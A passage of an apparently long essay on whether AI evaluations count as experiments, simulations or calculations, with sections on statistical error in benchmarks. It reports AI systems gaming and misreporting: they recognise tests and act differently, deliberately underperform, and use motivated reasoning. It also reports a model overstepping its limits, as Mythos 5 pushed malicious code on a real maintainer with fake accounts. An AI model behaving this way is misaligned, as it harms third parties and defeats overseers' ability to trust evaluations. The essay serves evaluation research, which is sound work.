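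The result is much weaker evidence about how the robot would do at other work. A warehouse owner who wanted to know whether it could pack clothes would have to argue that this is similar in the relevant ways to sorting stiff metal brackets, even though clothes don't keep their shape. Running the demonstration in a real factory doesn't show that the two tasks are similar. Parker's point therefore applies to the factory as well as to the simulated kitchen.

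### Real people in a real laboratory

In their trial, Hong and colleagues studied people using AI models rather than the models alone. Carro and colleagues would not count this trial as a capability evaluation, but it addresses whether an AI model would enable an untrained person to do dangerous laboratory work, which is what many evaluations are meant to predict.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a kind that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The assessors did not know which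 group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. This is no evidence that the AI models helped, but too few people in either group finished for it to be good evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 per cent with AI models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

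The other results suggest that the AI models helped somewhat. Of the people with AI models, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

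This study is an experiment by any standard, since it has a control group and random assignment. It is also a simulation in the broad sense that Parke uses, which covers studies of any kind of model, including model aeroplanes in wind tunnels. Parke sees no clear line between experiment and simulation in this sense. Hong and colleagues write that they designed the laboratory to "simulate the scenario" of a beginner who learns these skills without outside help. Everything in the laboratory was made of the same kind of material as what it represented, but the volunteers still stood in for other people.

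Several parts of the trial's design may have affected how useful the AI models seemed. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off, so the volunteers may have got more help than a member of the public would. They also supplied the equipment and materials, which made the work easier for both groups but meant the trial couldn't test whether AI models help people obtain them. The volunteers had only four hours of training in how to use AI models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture for analysis. More practised or determined users might have got more help from the models. Some of these differences could make the models seem more dangerous than they were and others less, so the overall effect is unknown.

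The trial does give a reason for caution about question sets. Hong and colleagues chose AI models that scored high on biology benchmarks, and the best AI models were already beating experts on some of these. Yet when volunteers were assembling DNA, the models in the trial often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Hong and colleagues think that the benchmarks may have overestimated the help beginners would get, and that the trial may also have underestimated what better-prepared beginners could do.

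For anyone concerned about present risks, the trial also lacks the one advantage evaluators usually have, that of testing the weights in use. The volunteers mostly used AI models that companies had released by June 2025, and those companies have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Repeating the trial with a current AI model would take another eight weeks of laboratory work and about 150 more volunteers, while an evaluator could put the 200 questions to the model in an afternoon.

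## AI models that recognise a test

AI models can now often tell that they are being tested, so evaluators face a version of a risk present in all experiments on people. A subject can react to the experiment itself as well as to whatever the experimenter changes. The volunteers in Hong and colleagues' laboratory, for example, knew that researchers were studying them. Some may have worked harder than they would have at home, and others may have given up sooner because nothing of their own was at stake.

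### What people do in experiments

In the early 1960s the psychologist Martin Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, told them to add neighbouring numbers and left the room. Each sheet required 224 additions. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Orne then had volunteers tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still went on for hours. Many explained afterwards that they had thought the task was a test of endurance.

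Orne called the cues that suggest an experiment's purpose to its subjects "demand characteristics". In a later study with Karl Scheibe, he had people each spend four hours in the same ordinary room. Some first saw a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button, while the others were told that they were only a control group. Those who had seen the tray and button showed more of the strange effects associated with sensory deprivation.

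The best-known example of people reacting to a study is much weaker. Between 1924 and 1932, researchers varied the working conditions at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. In the usual story, output rose when they turned the lights up and rose again when they turned them down, because the workers were responding to the attention. The economists Steven Levitt and John List published an analysis of the surviving lighting data in 2011 and found only slight signs of this "Hawthorne effect". The experimenters had changed the lights on Sundays, and output tended to rise on Mondays whether or not the lights had changed. People do sometimes react to being in a study, but researchers need a comparison to tell whether they did, and by how much.

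### Galaxies and cars

A simulated galaxy cannot recognise a test. The program moves its particles according to gravity and other forces, and none of its rules depends on why the astronomer is running it. A programmer could simulate factory workers who speed up when a manager watches them, but they would be reacting to the simulated manager, under a rule the programmer wrote, and not to the researcher running the program.

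A machine can react to a test, however. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from the car's speed, steering and other signs. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. In 2015 US regulators announced that the cars were emitting up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A system can therefore behave differently in a test without having a human mind, as long as it can tell tests from ordinary use and its behaviour depends on the difference. Volkswagen's engineers built in both features on purpose, but an AI model may acquire them in training without anyone intending it.

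### How often AI models recognise a test

In this section, saying that an AI model recognises a test means only that it treats the situation as one in its answers, written reasoning or internal activity. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be an evaluation. The best AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A score of 0.83 means that the model would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83 per cent of the time.

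Needham and colleagues asked the AI models directly, so they measured whether the models could recognise a test, not whether they would have considered the question unprompted. Developers now also look for signs that a model has done so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which an AI model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable, and that people should weigh that absence alongside the evidence on test recognition. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of test recognition in that model than in its predecessor.

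An AI model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic also examines its internal activity. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator uses tools that read the AI model's internal activity to examine each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activity links recognition of the test to a concrete choice the AI model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

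According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether recognition made the AI model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, the 43 per cent figure is hard to use. An AI model could recognise every test and still give trustworthy results if it behaved as usual. Recognising even a tenth of its tests would make the results untrustworthy if it behaved quite differently in them. The true rate may also be higher than the measured one, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation.

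A test environment can reveal a lot about who is running the test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer system. Despite the Institute's precautions, the agent identified the Institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

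### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the Institute was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

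In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers out of the Institute's systems on 28 July. The Institute later wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

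Mythos 5 was right that it was in a test, but it referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas", as if the testers had made them up. Orne and Frederick Evans saw something similar in 1965, when many volunteers obeyed an instruction to throw acid at an assistant. The volunteers said afterwards that they had trusted the experimenters not to let anyone get hurt. They were right, because the experimenters had secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid.

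In August the Institute still did not know to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Institute set out to answer this by replaying the incident.

### What the replays varied

AI models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks they replace the record of their earlier work with a summary. For the Institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code to rerun the incident with different information. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise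 and that the internet was real.

Mythos 5 then carried on with the task for up to 50 turns. Another AI model made up the responses to its actions, so nothing it did could affect anyone. The researchers varied the number of clarifications from zero to 16 in steps of two and ran 25 replays with each number, 225 in all. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

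Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays even when the summary contained all 16 clarifications. Yet with about four or more, it usually said in answer to the separate questions that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of a further 25 replays.

This controlled comparison counts against the simplest excuse for Mythos 5, that it attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which a model treats evidence differently depending on which conclusion would let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers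 use one. Some answers treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, even though it was 2026.

The clarifications could still have had a small effect, because an AI model that attacked 89 per cent of the time would attack in all 25 replays about one time in twenty. The replays also show only whether the clarifications made Mythos 5 stop an attack it had already planned. They don't show whether having the information from the start would have prevented the plan.

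The clarifications would have been true in July but were false in the replays, because the maintainer was simulated. An AI model that recognised the replay as a simulation would have had good reason to ignore them. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised simulations so often. They think Mythos 5 did so too rarely to undermine their main findings, but they base this largely on its written reasoning.

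### Better behaviour or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight AI models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Newer Claude models tried this less often, in 1 per cent of runs for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

But the newer models also recognised the test more often. The possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as people intend) appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but much more often in that of the later Claude models. The researchers therefore could not be confident that better alignment explained the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the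 cause.

Recognising tests could produce such an improvement even if an AI model remained just as dangerous whenever it thought the situation was real. Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of the runs in which it does not recognise the test, and never attacks when it does. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, it will attack in 6 per cent of all runs. To match Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 per cent, it would have to recognise 99.5 per cent of tests. Recognition alone seems unlikely to explain so low a rate, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so nobody can rule this out from the written reasoning.

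Recognition can also make an AI model look worse. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it had concluded nobody could get hurt, 32 per cent may be too high an estimate for real situations. The direction of the error therefore depends on what the AI model takes the test to be. It may behave better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, and worse if it thinks it is playing a game.

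Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when an AI model says its surroundings are simulated. One reason is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its AI models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic from real use.

### Recognising the exam and having seen the paper

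Recognising a test is different from contamination, in which the test's questions were in the AI model's training text. Each can happen without the other. A newly written multiple-choice question still looks like a test, while a doctor who needs an answer for work may ask something that also appears in a published benchmark.

Contamination usually makes a score too high, since memorised answers count as correct. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a score misleading. If an AI model tries harder when it recognises a test, as students usually do in exams, its score may still be useful to someone who wants to know the most the model can do. The score is more likely to mislead a hospital that wants to know how carefully the model will work in routine use.

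Recognising a test is most troubling if the AI model then does badly on purpose. In 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems, along with documents saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. UK AISI distinguishes capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test what AI models will actually do. That distinction is useful, but a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the AI model did not deliberately underperform.

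The usual check for contamination is to write new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark in which AI models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to older flaws might have affected such results, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months.

New questions may also be harder. Suppose the AI model gets 70 per cent on the published science questions and 60 per cent on new ones. The evaluator can give both sets to an older AI model trained before either set was published. If the older model gets 50 per cent on each, the sets are probably about equally hard, and contamination is a likely explanation for the newer model's 10-point gap.

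To check whether a model recognises a test, the evaluator has to vary the signs that it is being tested. They could rewrite the same questions as messages from a busy doctor and compare the scores, though the new wording might make a question easier or harder for other reasons. Researchers with access to the weights can also try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the answers change.

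Orne recommended the simpler check of asking subjects afterwards what they thought the experiment was about. When the Institute did this with Mythos 5, 45 per cent of the model's answers identified the 100-scenario study as at least partly an alignment test, whereas the model had raised the idea in its reasoning in 2 per cent of runs. Neither figure shows how often recognition affected its behaviour. Asking may prompt an AI model to consider a possibility that it had not considered during the task, and its written reasoning may omit possibilities that it did consider.

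### Human subjects and AI models

Evaluators can learn a good deal from psychologists about hiding a study's purpose, but they can also reset a subject that has guessed it, which psychologists can't do with a person. The Institute could return Mythos 5 to the same moment 225 times, each time with no memory of the other replays. Researchers can therefore change a single sentence and test what is, for practical purposes, the same subject again.

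The resemblance only modestly supports calling evaluations experiments. It shows that an AI model can respond to parts of the set-up that the evaluator never meant to study, which fits Beisbart's idea that an experiment must give its object a chance to react. But an experiment does not require its object to recognise anything, as Lenski's work with bacteria shows. Someone who thinks evaluations are calculations can also reply that the signs of a test are just part of the input, so changing them would be expected to change the output.

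An evaluator who asks an AI model whether sound travels faster in water may also reveal that the model is being tested. The score accurately reflects the model's response to both the question and the sign of a test, but a doctor will ask only the question, so the score may not show how the model would answer the doctor. A hospital could avoid this problem by having experts mark the model's replies to real doctors, but it would then have no control over what the doctors asked.

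## Whether the label changes how far a result can be trusted

A hospital's managers may trust a score of 70 per cent more if the evaluator tells them that it came from an experiment. If the dependence thesis is true, they are right to, because the fact that a result came from an experiment is a good reason to believe it. The thesis is attractive partly because many people think that we learn more about the world from experiments than from simulations. Parke denies that this is true in general, while the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2017) argues in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation* that it is true under certain conditions.

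### Parke's case against a general advantage

Calling a study an experiment doesn't establish how strong its conclusions are, even though external validity is a supposed advantage of experiments. Lenski's conclusion about fossils, for example, needs much more argument than the one about *Salmonella*. Parke would judge each conclusion by how well the bacteria capture the features that matter to it.

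Scientists may also know enough about a system to learn as much from a simulation as from an experiment. Chemists can calculate how the angle between two bonds in DNA's backbone would change if they replaced one atom with another. Parke thinks making the change in a laboratory would cost far more and wouldn't help them answer the question any better.

The other supposed advantage of experiments is that they can surprise us, which Morgan also emphasised. One of Parke's counterexamples is Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer resources. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a test environment and killed any mutant that did better than before. The population kept adapting because the programs had evolved to detect the inputs used in the test environment and perform worse there, which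 kept them alive. Nobody had written this behaviour into the simulation, and it closely resembles the deliberate underperformance that worries people who test AI models.

Parke allows that real materials can contain hidden mechanisms that a simulation would lack. Barbara McClintock discovered by studying maize that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, and nobody could have programmed this into a simulation beforehand. But surprise doesn't make a result more credible. Researchers testing a hypothesis use controls partly to rule surprises out.

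### Roush's two conditions

Roush thinks critics of experiment often make unfair comparisons. If a weather simulation beats a tank of moist air, that shows only that a good simulation can be better than a poor experiment. Roush instead compares two equally skilled people with the same background knowledge who want to answer the same question about the world, one by experiment and one by simulation.

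In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden reported firing alpha particles, which have a positive charge, at thin gold foil. A few of the particles bounced back towards the source. Where the particles go depends on how positive charge is arranged inside an atom, which nobody yet knew. Geiger and Marsden did not need to know, because the gold atoms already had the right arrangement, whatever it was. Anyone simulating the foil with the same knowledge would have had to choose an arrangement, and the result would have depended on that choice. So the simulation could not have answered the question. Roush concludes that an experiment is better than an otherwise equal simulation if two conditions hold:

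1. The answer depends on something unknown, which the experimenter does not need to know in order to tell that the experiment answers the question.
2. The sample and the target belong to the same kind, in a way that justifies assuming that they share this unknown feature.

If scientists already know everything that affects the answer, Roush accepts that a simulation is just as good.

The second condition does not require the sample and the target to be made of the same material, and things that are, such as a rubber ball and a rubber tyre, can still behave differently. The kind also does not have to be natural. Testers can drive on a few tyres of one model and tell buyers how the others will perform because the factory makes them all alike, even if the composition of the rubber is a trade secret. But the kind has to suit the question. "Human being" is too broad for predicting how somebody's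 liver will respond to a drug, so researchers may have to study a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55 with hepatitis.

### Whether evaluations meet the conditions

An AI model is like the tyre, except that two copies of its weights can be identical. The evaluator does not need to know how the weights produce an answer, because running the model produces it. Anyone who predicts the score without running the model has to make assumptions about what it has learned. GPT-5's forecasts of benchmark scores were off by almost 15 points on average. A developer who has the weights could simulate the model exactly, but the simulation would be another running copy of it.

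An evaluation therefore meets both conditions if the evaluator claims only that this AI model gets 140 of these 200 questions right. The first condition is harder to meet if the evaluator claims that the AI model can reason about science. Geiger and Marsden could interpret their results as showing how alpha particles scatter from gold whatever the structure of the atom turned out to be. But if the AI model had memorised the answers, its score of 70 per cent would not show how well it reasons, so the evaluator does need to know something about how the AI model produced its answers.

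The second condition may not hold for a claim about the hospital. The hospital's copy of the AI model may be identical, but its doctors' questions may differ in kind from the 200 in the test. The AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, in which case the model under test and the model in use are different kinds of thing for some purposes. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft NIST guidance, describes a growing number of field reports that AI agents do less well in real use than on benchmarks. Its own evidence, which it calls preliminary, comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 AI models.

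Parke and Roush disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Parke accepts that experiments tend to be better when scientists know little about the target, which is close to Roush's first condition. Roush accepts that scientists can rarely choose between an experiment and an otherwise equal simulation. If the hospital's managers hear only that the score came from an experiment, they don't know whether Roush's conditions hold. To find out, they have to examine the AI model, the questions and the intended use, as Parke would also advise. Once they have done that, they learn nothing more from knowing that the evaluation is called an experiment.

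### One score, two margins of error

The label can still influence a number that evaluators publish. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger population, as Miller assumes, the standard error of the 70 per cent is about 3.2 points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

70 ± 1.96 × 3.24 = roughly 64 to 76 per cent

If evaluators drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the AI model's average over the whole population. But if the evaluation is a calculation on a fixed list with greedy decoding, the score is exactly 70 per cent and has no sampling error. On real hardware, batching might change the occasional letter, but that variation doesn't come from which questions the evaluator drew.

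The exact figure is the AI model's score on these questions, and the interval estimates how it would score on similar ones. Suppose a hospital pharmacy stocks 200 medicines and the evaluator asks one question about each. If the pharmacy cares only about those answers, there is no larger population to estimate, and 70 per cent is the whole result. If the 200 questions are examples of what doctors might ask, the hospital needs the interval.

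*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing AI models, calls an evaluation an experiment and its result a noisy estimate of a population quantity. The first description does not by itself justify the second. The pharmacy's test could meet all of Beisbart's conditions for an experiment and still concern only 200 medicines. Someone who regards evaluations as calculations could also use the questions to estimate a population average, as Beisbart and Norton used random points to estimate π/4, and would then need an interval around the estimate.

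NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) points out that two AI models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not across the larger population of similar questions. An evaluator could then truthfully report that one model is better on the benchmark and that nobody yet knows which is better at such questions in general.

If the AI model chooses its words at random, even its score on the fixed list is uncertain. In the earlier example, where the expected score was 65 per cent, asking every question several times reduces the two standard errors by different amounts:

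| Answers to each question | Standard error for these 200 questions | Standard error for the larger population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

An evaluator can bring the middle column as close to zero as they like by repeating the same questions, but the right-hand column never falls below about 1.6 points, because the repeats don't show how the AI model would do on other questions.

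Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 AI models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating the 495 results for one model as independent typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed 99. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80 per cent of the problems, so repeating them added little information. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14 per cent for the median model.

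*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example in which an AI model always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the other half, so it scores 50 per cent on every run. An evaluator who used the formula for a random sample would still report a margin of error. That margin would be wrong for the fixed benchmark but could be right for the larger population of problems.

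### Miller's tools

Miller's formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about the same passage. If the AI model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong. Let s be the mark for a question, s̄ the average mark and n the number of questions. Miller corrects the standard error (SE) as follows:

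clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum runs over every pair of different questions from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If marks within a group tend to be similar, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose the 200 questions come in 50 groups of four, and the AI model gets every question right in 35 groups and every question wrong in the other 15. Its score is still 70 per cent, but the sum is 126, so the standard error is √(0.00105 + 126/40,000), or about 6.5 points, the same as with 50 independent questions. The interval is now 57 to 83 per cent. Real groups are seldom so uniform. Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark but raised it by only 10 per cent on another.

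Comparing two AI models on the same questions can have the opposite effect and make the result more precise. Suppose A gets 140 right and B gets 150, so B leads by 5 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.5 points for the difference and an interval from about −4 to 14, which leaves open which model is better. But the evaluator can also compare the two marks for each question:

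paired SE = √[variance of (B's mark − A's mark) / n]

Suppose only B is right on 14 questions, only A is right on 4, and they get the same mark on the other 182. The variance of the difference in marks per question is 18/200 − 0.05², or 0.0875, and the standard error is √(0.0875/200), about 2.1 points. The interval for B's lead is now roughly 1 to 9 points, which is fairly good evidence that B would also do better on similar questions. Agricultural researchers use a similar method when they grow two varieties of wheat side by side, so that differences in soil affect both.

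An evaluator can also work out beforehand how many questions they need. Miller's formula is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two AI models' expected marks. Each σ² measures the randomness in one AI model's answers, and each K is the number of times that model answers each question. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 give a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

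In Miller's example, the answers involve no randomness, ω² is 1/9 and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03² = about 970

With 200 questions, the same evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 6.6 points or more. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. If the model's answers vary randomly, asking each question several times also helps. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

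### Small sets of questions

All these calculations rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that this approximation is unreliable for small sets of questions. They generated artificial evaluation results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

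The usual formula for the margin of error fails completely when an AI model gets everything right or everything wrong. Suppose an evaluator sets 20 dangerous tasks and the model fails them all. The formula gives a success rate of zero, plus or minus zero, which implies that the model is certain to fail the next task. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, another standard formula, or a Bayesian interval. In this example the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 per cent, which would reassure a regulator much less.

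Bowyer and colleagues' warning hardly affects the 200 science questions, for which the Wilson interval is 63 to 76 per cent. They do not set a strict minimum number of questions. The problem matters most for specialised tests, where experts must write and check each task and evaluators may be able to afford only a few dozen.

### Errors that no margin covers

A margin of error allows for chance in which questions the evaluator drew, but not for mistakes in the evaluator's software. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the software cuts off the long ones so that the AI model never sees the last option. This costs the model 8 correct answers, so it scores 70 per cent instead of 74. The interval of 64 to 76 happens to include 74. With 20,000 questions and the same fault, the interval would be about 69.4 to 70.6, which excludes 74, and the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong figure.

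Symons and Horner argue in *Software Intensive Science* (2014) that faults of this sort make software different from other scientific tools. A program typically has about one branch, a point where it can do one of two things, for every ten lines. A 300-line program would then have about 30 branches and about a billion (2³⁰) possible paths. Testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. Testing a 1,000-line program at that rate would take trillions of times the age of the universe, and much scientific software runs to over 50,000 lines.

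When scientists can't check errors individually, they usually take a random sample. Symons and Horner reply that nothing guarantees that software errors will follow the patterns that statistics requires. They show only that nobody is entitled to assume the errors are random, not that they never are. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, likewise object to applying methods meant for random hardware failures to software. Unlike a chip, which may wear out at an unpredictable time, a line of code that cuts off long questions will do so every time.

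But even if the faults are not random, the evaluator can choose inputs at random. If the program handles 300 randomly chosen questions without a fault, the evaluator can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such questions, however many paths it contains. The test does not show how the program handles unusual questions that the sample was unlikely to include. Symons and Horner themselves accept that people can sometimes certify software for particular conditions. An airbag's software, for example, does not need testing at 300 miles an hour.

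Symons and Horner's argument applies less to the AI model in an evaluation than to the software around it, such as the servers, the scaffold and the scoring program. The core of a transformer takes about 50 lines of pseudocode and has hardly any branches, so it is simple by their measure. Its replies are unpredictable because it has billions of weights, not because of the number of paths through its code. Testing the surrounding software with another program helps, but Symons and Horner point out that somebody then has to test that program too.

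### What an evaluator should check under each label

Each label comes from a field with its own habits of checking, and its most useful effect may be to remind evaluators of them.

| If the evaluation is | The evaluator should | For example |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Check the computation | Confirm which weights were loaded and score the replies with a second, independently written program |
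| A simulation | Verify the program and validate the simulation model | Check that a mock records system runs as designed and that its patients resemble real ones |
| An experiment | Use controls and replicate the result | Change one part of the prompt at a time and have another team repeat the test |
| The use of an instrument | Calibrate the instrument | Compare an AI grader's marks with experts' marks for each AI model |
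| A measurement | Have a theory of the property | State what makes a science question hard and check that success falls as it increases |

Many of these checks are used in more than one field. Roush compares debugging a program to adjusting laboratory apparatus until it works as intended, and points out that experimenters and people who run simulations both compare their results with known values. An evaluator who has experts mark 50 replies by hand to calibrate the grader may also discover that the program has been cutting off questions. The evaluator can run this check without deciding whether to call the evaluation an experiment.

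They could in principle make every check in the table, although some checks would compete for money or conflict with each other. Another team can replicate a result most closely with the same questions, but publishing those questions may let later AI models learn them. The evaluator can reduce this risk by sharing the questions only with other testers. Greedy decoding makes a computation easier to check, but the hospital may use random sampling. Running the test with both settings eases this conflict, at up to twice the cost.

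The checks an evaluator needs to make depend on what they claim. If they report only that the AI model got 140 of 200 listed questions right, they have to check the computation and the answer key, but they do not need a theory of scientific reasoning. They need that theory if they go on to say that the model reasons well, and they need evidence from conditions like the hospital's if they recommend the model to the hospital. These requirements apply whether the evaluation is called a calculation or an experiment, and neither label shows that the evaluator has met them.

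Miller hopes that proper statistical tools will lead people to see their evaluations as informative experiments and not as "a series of contests to produce the largest number". Evaluators can use those tools whatever they call their work. But Roush sees a practical reason to keep the distinction between experiment and simulation. Scientists who think simulations are just as good may stop asking questions that only an experiment could answer. Roush's example is the proposal to destroy the last known stocks of the smallpox virus, which would rule out experiments on features of the virus that nobody yet understands well enough to simulate. Deleting the only copy of a retired AI model's weights would likewise rule out tests that nobody has thought of yet. Calling a cheap benchmark an experiment could have the effect Roush fears, if a hospital takes the word as a reason not to pay for a trial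 on its own wards.
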